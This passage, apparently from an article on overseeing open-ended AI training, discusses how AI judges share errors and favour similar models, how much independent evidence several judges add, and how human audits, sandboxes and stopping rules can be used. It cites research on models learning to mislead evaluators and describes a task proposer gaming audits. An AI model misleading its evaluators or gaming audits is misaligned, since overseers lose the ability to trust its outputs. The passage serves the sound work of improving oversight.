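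The researchers then used some of the models as judges. Judges marked a wrong answer correct whenever it matched their own, so they overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same company. They underestimated stronger models because they marked correct answers wrong on questions they couldn't answer themselves. A judge of tasks might similarly pass a weaker proposer's mistakes and reject a stronger proposer's best ideas.

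Using a separate model as judge may not be enough. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) compared 9 judges with 39 models and found that every judge tended to give higher scores to models more similar to itself.

### How much several judges add

The usual reply is to ask several judges and trust their agreement. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimated how much independent evidence a group of judges provides. If n judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, the equivalent number of independent judges is

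n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Ten judges were built from five openly available models, each with two styles of prompt. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.21, so the ten were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Adding more judges of the same kind would soon stop helping, because at this correlation any number of them is equivalent to at most 1/0.21, or about 4.8, independent judges.

They also compared smaller and larger groups on pairs of answers where one was known to be better. The pairs came from RewardBench, which covers a range of subjects, and PKU-SafeRLHF, which was built for safety training.

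| Judges | Equivalent independent judges, RewardBench | Majority correct, RewardBench | Equivalent independent judges, PKU-SafeRLHF | Majority correct, PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five open models | 2.8 | 70.5% | 2.3 | 69.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 1.4 | 93.3% | 1.4 | 68.0% |
| Those three and three Gemini models | 1.9 | 90.0% | 2.0 | 67.3% |
| All eleven | 3.8 | 91.5% | 3.1 | 71.3% |

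The three leading models from different companies provided little more independent evidence than one judge, but they were the most accurate group on RewardBench. Independence is therefore useful only if the added judges are also reasonably accurate. On the safety comparisons, the mixed group did best, but its lead over the three leading models was only about 10 of 300 pairs, which could be chance. Every group had low accuracy on these comparisons, which is a greater concern for a system that relies on AI judges to screen tasks for harm.

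Asking one model repeatedly adds even less. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* reports error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 among votes in juries drawn from a single Qwen3 model. At a correlation of 0.95, ten votes are equivalent to about 1.05 independent votes. Judges from different model families also made correlated errors when they all received the same prompt.

### Audits, sandboxes and stopping rules

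People don't share all of a model's blind spots, so regular human audits can catch mistakes that every AI judge misses. Audits also supply labels for updating a judge. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small trusted set of examples to measure each judge's accuracy, find shared errors and choose how to combine the votes. In their test with 100 human-labelled examples for each of eight sets of factual claims, the procedure chose a simple majority vote every time. The labels may be more useful for deciding how far to trust the judges than for designing a complicated vote. In an open-ended system, the trusted set also needs new examples as the tasks change.

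Audits work only as long as people understand the tasks. Hughes and colleagues point out that if a system's artefacts became too complex for people to learn from, the system would no longer be open-ended to them, and people could no longer give it informed direction. Sheth and colleagues cite 2024 research by Wen and others on language models that learn to mislead their evaluators. Similarly, if audit results feed into the proposer's reward, the proposer may learn to write tasks that merely look good to auditors. Keeping some audits out of training gives developers a measure that the system isn't directly optimising.

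A sandbox is a closed environment in which the learner's actions can't affect anything outside. It limits the damage when a judge approves a dangerous task, and Sheth and colleagues suggest using such restrictions while oversight methods improve. But a sandbox doesn't make the judge more accurate, and the learner keeps any dangerous skill it practised there.

A stopping rule sets out in advance what result will halt training. Suppose people audit 100 randomly chosen tasks each week and stop the system if they find three or more harmful ones. If 5% of tasks are harmful, each audit has an 88% chance of stopping the system. If only 1% are harmful and the developers consider that acceptable, each audit has an 8% chance of stopping it, and the chance of at least one stop over ten weeks is 56%. Requiring more harmful tasks before stopping would reduce these false alarms but let real problems continue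 for longer.

The stopping rule should also depend on tests of the learner itself, because an audit of tasks can't detect the loss of safety that Shao and colleagues measured. Stopping prevents further damage but doesn't undo what the learner has already learned. To undo it, developers have to restore a copy saved before the problem began, and a gradual decline may make it hard to tell which copy that is.
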